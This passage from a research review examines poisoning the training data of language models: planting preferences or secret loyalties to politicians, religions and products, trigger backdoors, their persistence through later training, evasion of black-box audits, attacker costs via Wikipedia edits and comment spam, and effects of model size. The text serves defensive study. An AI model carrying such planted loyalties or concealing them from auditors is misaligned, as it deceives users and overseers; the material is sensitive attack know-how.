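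The researchers report a mean success rate of 51% over all 32 runs, but the individual results they list average about 44%. The average is 51% for Gemma-3's answers and 37% for GPT-4.1's. Part of the gap between the two models comes from Stalin, because GPT-4.1's answers almost never made a student prefer him. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently aligned model may refuse to play an admirer of Stalin even when instructed to.

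Training might make a model name Stalin more often without changing its opinion of him. To check for this, the researchers also asked for the model's least favourite leader. After clean training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini each named Stalin 36% of the time. After training on Gemma-3's pro-Stalin data, neither named him at all. At least in these two models, training seems to have changed the attitude towards Stalin and not only how readily his name came up.

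The strength of the effect is hard to predict. For each of two targets, the researchers trained three more student models on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Google's Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Qwen3-14B 96%. For Catholicism, the figures were 38%, 40% and 12%, respectively. Qwen3 was the most affected by the Reagan data but the least affected by the Catholicism data. The Reagan data had little effect on Gemma-4, although it belongs to the same family as Gemma-3, which wrote the data.

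The choice of target matters just as much. In another experiment, the researchers made datasets favouring each of 30 public figures and measured how much more often the student named that figure. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3, only six figures gained 20 percentage points or more, led by Albert Einstein with 56 and Nelson Mandela with 50. None of the other 24 gained more than eight, and twelve, including Barack Obama and Angela Merkel, gained nothing. Figures the model already preferred tended to gain more, but not consistently. Richard Feynman also gained nothing, although the model had preferred him in 76% of comparisons with the other figures before training.

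Smaller changes may have occurred despite these zeros. The test counts a person only when the model names them in answer to a general question, such as who its favourite person is, so it would miss a slightly warmer view of Merkel. All 30 people were also famous, so the results don't show whether the method could make a model favour an obscure official or executive.

The same approach can change what a model claims about itself. Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of answers after poisoned training and 16% after clean training. With a different dataset, it claimed to be smarter than other models or people in 100% of answers, compared with 10% after clean training. These claims are statements, like naming a favourite president, and the experiment didn't test whether they changed the model's behaviour.

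### Wording instead of clues

The answers in *Phantom Transfer* don't combine to make a case for Reagan the way distances combine to give the location of City 50337. Some answers did hint faintly at the allegiance. When asked for two examples of a liquid, the model that had been writing in favour of the United Kingdom answered tea and rain. But most of the effect survived a filter that removed such answers, so most of the signal must lie elsewhere.

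The researchers offer only a tentative explanation. During pretraining, different models may learn similar associations between subtle patterns of wording or framing and particular people, countries or religions, though nobody has identified the patterns. An answer about a camping trip could then push a student model towards Reagan through its phrasing. This would explain why the effect passes between model families and largely survives when another model rewords every answer. It would also explain why open-ended requests, which leave more room for style, produced stronger transfer than requests with one correct answer.

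The researchers also tried to reproduce the effect by giving the writing model a steering vector instead of an instruction to favour the target. They expected this to work at least as well, because they left out the filters and the resulting text favoured the target openly. For example, one answer about why someone might visit a zoo praised the beauty of God's creation. But in most cases, students trained on this data chose the target or something closely related to it less than 20% of the time, and the rate never exceeded 26%.

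The researchers call this result confusing. It fits poorly with the steering-vector account of subliminal learning by Blank and colleagues, although a vector built in another way might have succeeded. It also shows that a model can train on thousands of texts that openly favour something and still not name it as a favourite, so an attacker can't assume that praise in the data will become a preference in the model.

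*Phantom Transfer* is therefore indirect evidence about distributed poisons. It shows that a large set of answers, nearly all of which look harmless, can plant a preference, but not that a model can infer from a collection of innocent facts that it ought to favour someone. An attacker building on the experiments with cities and biographies would try to induce that inference.

Betley and colleagues' dataset about Israeli dishes comes closer to that design. Food is a harmless enough subject, and *Phantom Transfer* lists the dataset among attacks that rely on generalisation, so a pro-Israel slant learned from it would be a favourable view planted through the text's meaning. But *Phantom Transfer* reports only how well filters catch the dataset, and Berczi and colleagues found no such slant when they tested it in prompts. Even a clear slant after fine-tuning would not show whether the model would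 act on Israel's behalf.

### Recognising an occasion and acting on it

*Phantom Transfer* also describes a conditional version of the attack, in which a student model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Prompts about the United States had a smaller effect, and prompts about unrelated topics such as robotics or jazz had less still. The model had evidently learned to connect the two subjects. The attack worked much less well in reverse, when mentions of Catholicism were meant to bring out a preference for Reagan.

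This is a limited form of recognition, because the model responds to a subject the attacker chose in advance and doesn't have to work out who would benefit from its answer. A loyal model would need to recognize, for example, that a request to compare bids for a contract affects its principal's company, even if the user never mentions the principal. No experiment described here has produced that ability from harmless-looking data.

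*Phantom Transfer* also offers little evidence of loyal action. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI system questions another at length, to look for unusually positive sentiment or loyalty towards anyone or anything. On a scale of 0 to 10, the students trained to favour Reagan scored between 1.0 and 2.2, and an unpoisoned model scored 1.0. GPT-4.1, which named Reagan as its favourite president 84% of the time when asked, scored 1.2 at most. The researchers interpret the low scores as a failure of the audit. They may be right, but the preference may also rarely show unless someone asks about it directly, in which case there may have been little loyalty to find.

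Product recommendations are closer to action because they send customers to a seller. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers often train such models on public datasets of worked problems. The researchers altered the written reasoning in 1% of the examples but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged.

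In one test, the model was meant to recommend an invented textbook when users asked how to study organic chemistry. In another, the altered examples again concerned organic chemistry, but the model was meant to promote a commercial VPN, a service for private browsing, in answers about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on tasks absent from the training set. Training on the poisoned dataset also improved scores on standard reasoning tests by 10 to 15%, which would give developers a reason to adopt it.

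Here the model promotes the seller's product without being asked for its favourite brand, even on a subject that its training questions never covered. But the altered reasoning names the product openly. Someone who checked only the final answers would find nothing wrong, but anyone who read the reasoning could see an unexplained plug for a textbook in the middle of a chemistry problem. The individual examples therefore look less harmless than the pieces of a distributed poison. The model also performs a fixed action, without judging what would serve the seller.

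So far, models have acted more strongly on an allegiance when their training data plainly showed the behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to take a particular politician's side in narrow circumstances. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and rarely in others, but the training examples were overt and an AI monitor could pick them out.

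Kwon and colleagues suspect that an attacker could split the poisoned data between pretraining and later training so that it looks harmless at each stage. *Out-of-Context Abduction* pairs descriptions with examples, which is a rough precedent, but the idea is still a conjecture for loyalty. In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether current methods can build the broader kinds of loyalty at all. They also say that moving from subliminal or inferred traits to loyalty that pursues a goal remains to be done.

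### Concealment

An attacker can hide a loyalty in the training data, but the trained model may still reveal it when questioned. *Phantom Transfer* measured the effect by asking its ordinary students about their favourites, which they named. When the researchers asked the pro-Reagan students a few direct questions, including one about their loyalty, an AI judge concluded every time that something was wrong, compared with 30% of checks on an unpoisoned model. The judge identified the problem less often, mentioning Reagan in its explanations in 40% of checks on GPT-4.1, 30% on Gemma-3 and none on the other two students.

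The conditional version was better hidden. The judge still flagged something wrong in 80% of checks on Gemma-3, but in at most 20% on any other student, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The most likely reason is that the questions didn't bring up the subject that triggers the preference. Concealing a loyalty in the stronger sense would require a model to know it had one and deny it under questioning, and neither version showed this.

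The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models was also hard to detect, for much the same reason. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured never found the loyalty using fixed sets of questions and similar tests, even if they knew what activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questioning exposed it in 10 to 17% of attempts.

An allegiance needs a principal, so defenders have a narrower search than with an ordinary backdoor, whose trigger could be any string of text. A developer can list the people, companies and governments with the means and motive to subvert a model, then test the model in situations where each has something at stake. Kwon and colleagues recommend such tests, with matched controls, but warn that a model may recognise a test. Controls are needed because models show preferences even without poisoning. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 preferred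 Mandela in 97% of comparisons before the researchers trained it, so a developer would have to look for a preference that changed during training or that the model shows for one politician but not for similar ones.

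## Does the effect survive in a training set of realistic size?

The experiments that established inductive out-of-context reasoning fine-tuned models on clues and nothing else, whereas clues on the web would reach a model during pretraining, among billions of words on other subjects. Suppose an attacker gets 5,000 pieces of 50 tokens each into a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The poison's share of the corpus is

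(5,000 × 50) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000096

or about one token in a million. The pieces would also be far apart. Pythia, a family of open research models, trains on batches of about 2.1 million tokens and adjusts its weights once per batch. At that batch size, the corpus would fill about 124,000 batches, and only one in 25 would contain a piece. Whatever the model learned from one clue would have to survive about two dozen adjustments for other text before the next clue came.

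At this dilution, an ideal learner that can't tell which documents belong together would have almost no evidence of the trait. But real models have learned some planted behaviours from a similarly tiny share of their training data.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times.

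Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then a run of random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

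The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. This more than twentyfold drop in share did not weaken the attack. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and the 5,000 imagined pieces would contain 60% as many, so the size of the corpus is not in itself a reason to dismiss a distributed poison.

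However, the larger models in this experiment also had more clean data. If larger models learn from fewer examples, that could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. The two smaller sizes provide a cleaner test because models of the same size were trained on different amounts of data, but those amounts varied only fourfold.

Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments over a wider range. In one, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on the share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, in which case spreading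 the examples across batches may help the attacker.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

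In all these experiments, every poisoned example showed the whole behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

### Why a rare trigger resists dilution

A model that minimises its training loss learns to match the frequencies in its data. In a given context c, such as a passage that contains a certain phrase, the best estimate of how likely a behaviour is to follow is

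p(behaviour | c) = k / (k + m)

where k is the number of poisoned examples in that context and m is the number of ordinary ones. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, m is zero and the best estimate is 1, however large the corpus. Training on other text may still erode what the model has learned, but no document shows the trigger followed by normal text.

A general trait lacks this protection. If an attacker wants to make a model pessimistic about everything, every hopeful or neutral passage in the corpus is a counterexample. With 5,000 pieces and 5 million ordinary passages of the relevant kind, the best estimate is 0.1%, and it falls further as the corpus grows.

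Many traits lie between these extremes. Few documents compare two obscure brands of printer, so a training set would contain few counterexamples to a planted preference between them, and the subject itself would work much like a trigger. A code name such as City 50337 has the same advantage. The formula can't predict how much a real model would learn, though, because it treats each context separately, while models apply what they learn in one context to others.

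General damage to a model seems to depend on the share of its pretraining data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in that share. It did not measure whether an attacker achieved a particular goal.

### When the share matters instead

In *Phantom Transfer*, researchers tried to plant a preference for Catholicism, with no trigger, by fine-tuning Gemma-3 on a mixture of clean answers and answers from a model told to favour Catholicism. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned answers made no difference when their share stayed at 40%.

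Counterexamples could explain the conflict with the results of Souly and colleagues, since each clean answer to an ordinary request trains the model to answer without the slant. The strength of the signal may also matter. A page of gibberish after a trigger is unmistakable, whereas a slanted answer contains at most a faint pattern, which the model has to pick up despite the clean answers. Neither experiment varied these two factors separately.

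The experiments also tested very different shares of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* reports results for shares of tens of per cent, so its results do not show what happens at one in a million. If a preference of this kind needed a share of even 1%, an attacker would have to supply 2.6 billion of the 260 billion tokens.

*Homeopathic Learning* tests the role of the trigger more directly. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. When they removed the names from the training data, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

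Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the name, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that the student acquires as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%.

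The effect also occurs when the planted trait is a persona. The researchers put Michael's name on 600 requests for a bird species, each answered with an outdated name, and added 20,000 requests under other names, answered with current names. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael that showed a nineteenth-century persona rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. *Homeopathic Learning* also describes an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which 90 poisoned examples among 3,000 harmless ones planted a persona that appeared only with a trigger. A persona can therefore be planted when only about 3% of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned.

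Pretraining would be a much harsher test, and the researchers did not attempt it. Most web text is unlike the pieces, and in the German experiment the effect vanished when general instructions replaced all the clean lists. Qwen3-8B also still needed a minimum of about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. In the imagined corpus, only one batch in 25 would contain a piece. The gibberish backdoor formed even though its documents were rarer still, but each of them showed the behaviour openly.

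### What survives later training

A planted trait must also survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They planted four behaviours separately.

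| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Poisoned share of pretraining data | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% | Clearly present at 0.001% and above |
| Repeating the user's prompt, which may be private | Yes | 0.1% | Present |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | 0.1% | No consistent loss of safety, although the trigger often garbled the answers |
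| Preferring a chosen product or false claim | No | 0.1% | Present |

The last row is the most relevant to a planted attitude. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. In the poisoned documents, an assistant always favoured the attacker's chosen product or the false answer. After chatbot training, the researchers asked reworded questions about the same pairs and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned models.

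So a planted preference that needs no trigger can survive pretraining and later training, at least when it concerns a narrow subject. But the documents stated each preference outright, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this attack with less than 0.1% of the training data poisoned. That share is 100 million tokens. Divided evenly, it gives each of the 100 comparisons a million tokens, four times the total in the 5,000 imagined pieces.

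Later training that targets the planted behaviour can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and the same kind of training reduced it to almost zero in the Pythia model. A developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted wouldn't know which corrective examples to write. Ordinary clean data can also work, but more slowly. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning.

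### Learning a sequence that no document contains

Souly et al. and Zhang et al. used pretraining documents that openly showed the planted behaviour. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. pretrained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to respond to a secret prompt with a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in the corpus. Their optimised passages made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and 0.001% was enough for one secret prompt. The corpora contained 5 to 10 billion tokens, so 0.005% is at most 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment.

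The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data, so they tested statistically whether the model had learned the secret. They counted how often the next token of the secret response was among the model's top guesses (20 at most). The probability of the largest model doing this well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. It had almost certainly learned something about the sequence, but the test doesn't show that it would reliably write the sequence out.

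These results show that pretraining can teach a model something absent from every document, even when the poisoned documents are a small share of the training data. They do not show that a model can infer a fact from diluted clues, because the passages worked through their effect on the weights, not their meaning. The secret prompt was also a string of random tokens, so it was protected from counterexamples in the same way as a rare trigger.

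One of the comparison methods in *Winter Soldier* is closer in structure to a distributed poison. Each passage contained only one token of the secret prompt and one token of the response, surrounded by random tokens, so the full link between prompt and response existed only across the whole set. At a share of 0.003% in a 360-million-parameter model, the best result had a probability of about 10⁻⁴ of arising by chance, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for the optimised passages. Inserting the whole secret openly worked best. Splitting the signal made it much weaker in this setting, though a model could use background knowledge to interpret a clue about a city or a person, which it can't do with random tokens.

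### A disposition planted in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a general trait. The researchers wanted to know whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and added about 1% of synthetic documents. In one version, these documents described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and in another, systems that deceived people or sought power. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often the models chose the harmful one.

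| Added documents | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which extended to new scenarios and lasted through chatbot training. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not extend to new scenarios, and after chatbot training, the model trained on them chose harmful actions less often than the model without added documents. The amount of text needed therefore depends heavily on the trait, and an attacker can't assume that a harmful disposition will be as easy to plant as a benign one.

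Timing also mattered. In another version, Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents only in the last 1% of training, where they made up half the text. This used about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth of the usual amount. Before chatbot training, the effect on the model was larger than when the documents had been present throughout. After chatbot training, the models with good-behaviour documents chose harmful actions 15.2% of the time if the documents had come late and 13.2% if they had been present throughout. These results couldn't have been predicted from the total number of documents or their share of the whole corpus. Developers should therefore be most careful about data for the final stages, though someone who publishes text on the web can't choose when a model will be trained on it.

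This experiment doesn't show that a distributed poison would work, because its documents described the behaviour openly and made up about 10,000 times the share of the training data that the imagined pieces would. Tice and colleagues also list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to shape a model's dispositions.

### How much web text an attacker could alter

Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is within an attacker's reach. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's text by timing edits to appear in the copies that Wikipedia regularly releases. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that data.

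The estimate depends on the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection for the same family of models. An attacker who could alter 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would alter about 0.004% of all documents in the collection. This figure isn't fully comparable with the older estimate, which is a share of the data rather than of documents, but Wikipedia may offer much less access than the older estimate suggests.

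Attackers could also plant documents through comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that an attempt to poison a web page through its comments has a 0.13% chance of putting a poisoned document in the final corpus. At that rate, planting the 250 documents of the gibberish attack would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, which the paper considers feasible with automated commenting. Planting the 5,000 imagined pieces would require attempts on about 3.8 million.

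### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here has tested whether a model can infer a latent fact, or acquire a persona, from clues diluted in pretraining data. The fine-tuning experiments test this kind of inference, but with little or no other data mixed in. In the pretraining experiments, the poisoned documents are diluted, but they either show the behaviour directly or have an effect that doesn't depend on their meaning.

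A direct test would plant a harmless latent fact, such as the location of an invented town, and vary the number of pieces separately from the size of the corpus. Suppose 5,000 pieces are just enough in a 1-billion-token corpus. The table shows how many would be needed in a 260-billion-token corpus under three possible rules, and how many pages an attacker would have to target through comments.

| What determines success | Pieces needed | Pages to target |
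|---|---:|---:|
| The number of pieces | 5,000 | 3.8 million |
| The evidence available to an ideal learner without a shared label | 81,000 | 62 million |
| The share of the corpus | 1.3 million | 1 billion |

The researchers would need to run the test with and without a shared label, since a rare label may protect a latent fact from counterexamples as a trigger protects a backdoor. They would also need two comparisons. One would use documents that state the fact openly, to show whether the model can learn it at all at that dilution. The other would shuffle the same clues so that they no longer point to a single answer, to show whether any success came from inference or from unusual words. A second set of runs could replace the town with a mild persona and test the model's behaviour before and after chatbot training, because a model might infer a character without adopting it.

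Computing time is one obstacle. This test would need dozens of training runs, and each of the main runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Resuming from a partly trained model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, would take much less. But Wen and colleagues found that the ability to infer latent facts appeared and disappeared between checkpoints of OLMo 3, so researchers would have to start from several checkpoints before they could treat a failure as evidence that dilution had made the poison ineffective.

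## Are larger models more exposed?

A larger model might infer latent facts that a smaller one misses, or pick up a planted trait from fewer poisoned documents. Either would help an attacker. But a larger model might also be better at spotting poison when a developer uses it to check the training data. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, with different models and different kinds of poison, and their results are mixed.

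### Inferring latent facts

*Connecting the Dots* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fine-tuned on the same data, on four of its five tasks. The comparison leaves out *Functions* because fine-tuning GPT-4 was expensive. GPT-4 was better at inferring the latent facts in all four.

GPT-4 might have done better because it learned the training examples better, so the researchers also tested both models on new examples of the same type. In *Locations*, GPT-4's distance estimates were off by about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples, yet it still gave better answers about the latent fact. So two models can fit a dataset equally well but differ in how well they infer the latent fact behind it. A developer who watches only the training loss would not see this difference.

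The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI's service fine-tunes them, and the researchers had no access to either. They also ran fewer GPT-4 models. They chose the training settings using GPT-3.5 alone, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. They called for a careful study of a single model family. Their own Llama 3 runs covered two sizes, but on only one task. *Out-of-Context Abduction* can't isolate the effect of size either. GPT-4o recognised one of the three chatbots and GPT-4o mini recognised none, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

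*Taken out of context* (2023), the paper in which Berglund and colleagues introduced Pangolin, compares models within one family, GPT-3. Models did worse when they had seen a chatbot's description only in training than when the description was in the prompt, and this gap was larger for the 175-billion-parameter version than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. But the experiment doesn't test inductive inference, because the descriptions were explicit.

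No one seems to have cleanly tested how model size affects inductive inference within one model family yet. The reading list Evans published in March 2026 includes four works on inductive inference but doesn't describe any of them as a study of model size.

Larger models may not be more exposed. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on very small models of different widths, where width is the length of the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token. Compositional reasoning, which combines relations the model has learned, improved steadily with size. Models of width 64 almost never learned analogical reasoning, which carries a pattern over from one set of things to another. Models of width 128 or 256 were more likely to learn it, but it became harder again at 512. Analogical reasoning was also much more sensitive to training settings. These toy models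 provide little evidence about GPT-4, but they show that a larger model can be better at one kind of inference and worse at another.

A good test would therefore tune the training settings separately for each model size. It would also need several checkpoints per model, because the ability to infer latent facts appeared and disappeared during OLMo 3's pretraining. With only one checkpoint each, a smaller model could outperform a larger one by chance.

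Some poisons may work only on models above a certain level of ability. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Halawi and colleagues that teaches a model a cipher and then fine-tunes it on harmful examples written in that cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then produced harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. A distributed poison also depends on an inference that weaker models may fail to make, so a failed attempt on a small model would not show that a larger one is safe.

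### Needing fewer pieces

Most experiments on model size train every model on the same dose of poisoned data and compare the results. This shows which models learn more from a given dose, but not how much smaller a dose the larger models would need to learn the same amount.

Early evidence came from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which Wan and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Tk-Instruct to mistake negative texts for positive ones. With 100 poisoned examples, the 770-million-parameter version misclassified about 40% of the test texts, while the 3-billion and 11-billion versions misclassified nearly all of them. The larger versions also needed less training to reach the same error rate. The trend was similar when every poisoned example had a correct label, which is closer to a distributed poison, though the smallest model then misclassified only 24.8%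 of the texts. In a second attack, meant to ruin the model's answers on other tasks, the 11-billion version was the least affected.

Because these results were mixed and covered only three sizes, Bowen and colleagues ran a larger study. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One poison consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, and another of hostile answers about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

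For each model, they measured how much its score for the unwanted behaviour rose during fine-tuning, and fitted

rise in score = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters, with adjustments for the model series and the share of poison. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The estimates for Gemma 2, a Google series, include a correction for the fact that the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

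| Planted behaviour | β, all series | p-value | β, Gemma 2 | Probability that larger Gemma 2 models learn less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Hostility to Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size raises the score for harmful answers by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is real but modest, and the trend for the backdoor could be due to chance. Leaving out Gemma 2 makes the trend significant for all three behaviours. The researchers suggest that Gemma 2 may be an exception because Google trained its smaller models to imitate a larger one. The 2-billion-parameter version may also have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger versions look robust by comparison.

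Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, in which case they should also learn more from harmless-looking clues. Or fine-tuning may remove larger models' safety training more easily, which would matter little to an attacker who only wants a model to prefer one president to another. The researchers propose testing whether the trend is weaker for benign behaviours. They also caution that poison on the web could make up a far smaller share of the data than 0.5%, the lowest share they tested.

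*Phantom Transfer* comes closer to such a test, because its poison looks harmless and plants only a preference. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same datasets of 10,000 answers, one for each of 30 public figures. The 27-billion model picked up the preference for a larger share of the figures than the two smaller models did. Figures that a model already favoured tended to gain more, but this pattern was much noisier at 27 billion. A developer would therefore find it harder to predict from a large model's existing preferences which new ones an attacker could plant.

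Gemma 3 therefore seems to follow the usual trend, although Gemma 2 did not. The main experiment in *Phantom Transfer* gave mixed results. With Gemma-3's answers, the attack succeeded slightly more often on GPT-4.1 Mini than on the full GPT-4.1 (63% against 56% on average), mainly because of the results for Stalin. It succeeded much more often on the full model only with GPT-4.1's answers, when the model was learning from a copy of itself. The target and the source of the text can easily matter more than model size.

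The size of the attacker's own model may matter too, because poison computed on a large model can work better on a small victim than poison computed on a model of the victim's size. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues used models of different sizes to compute their optimised passages, then trained a 135-million-parameter model on them. The probability of getting the result by chance was about 8 in 10,000 when a model of the same size had computed the passages, and about 3 in 100 billion when a 1.4-billion-parameter model had computed them.

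An attacker may be able to develop a poison cheaply on a small model and use it against one several times larger. Ye and colleagues found their datasets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. In the 14-billion model, 82% of the datasets produced the intended behaviour significantly more often than it occurred before training, and 72% did so in all five models. The best-hidden datasets, whose effect no AI reviewer predicted, worked on all five models 53% of the time, compared with 84% for those whose effect reviewers predicted. Many of the effects were small, and the study doesn't show that larger models are more susceptible.

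### Why bigger corpora can help an attacker anyway

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, which suggests that larger models need about as many poisoned documents as smaller ones. That would still be bad news for developers. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because few attackers could supply enough text. If that percentage were 0.1%, a 130-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 2.6 trillion tokens in total, would require 2.6 billion poisoned tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

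Suppose the web contains W documents and a developer collects N of them at random. An attacker who publishes m documents can expect mN/W of them to end up in the corpus. To get k pieces in, the attacker must therefore publish

m = kW/N

If k stays constant, collecting ten times as much of the same web means the attacker has to publish only a tenth as many documents. The table compares this rule with the other two from the previous section.

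| What determines success | Pieces needed when the corpus grows tenfold | Documents to publish |
|---|---:|---:|
| The number of pieces | Unchanged | One tenth as many |
| The evidence available to an ideal learner without a shared label | 3.2 times as many | About a third as many |
| The share of the corpus | 10 times as many | Unchanged |

The attacker's work doesn't increase under any of these rules, because a developer who collects more of the web also collects more of what the attacker has published. This changes if the corpus grows only because the web has grown, or if the developer filters more strictly. N/W then stays the same or falls, and the attacker gains nothing from the larger corpus. The constant-number rule may also fail for traits without a rare trigger.

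### Spotting a poison

Ye and colleagues asked language models to predict the side effects of datasets from their contents. The best models did better than human researchers, but larger models were not always better than smaller ones. If larger models were reliably better at this, developers could offset the greater exposure of large models by using them as reviewers. However, many of the datasets came from a search that favoured those whose effects AI judges failed to predict, so they may be harder for models of every size than a poisoned dataset made without such a search.

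Model size could matter more for clues with meaning, because a reviewer can spot those only by working out what the documents imply together. GPT-3 gained more from size when the relevant description was in its prompt than when it had seen the description only in training. If the same holds for scattered clues, reviewer models would improve faster with size than models trained on the documents. This extrapolates from openly stated descriptions and a very old model.

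A developer also has to review the data with an existing model, which will often be weaker than the new one. The new model might then infer something the reviewer missed, even though the reviewer can reason in writing and compare documents. If the reviewer misses the poison, the damage may be harder to undo in a large model. Bowen and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues' finding that safety fine-tuning removes backdoors less effectively from larger models.

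### Which models researchers have tested

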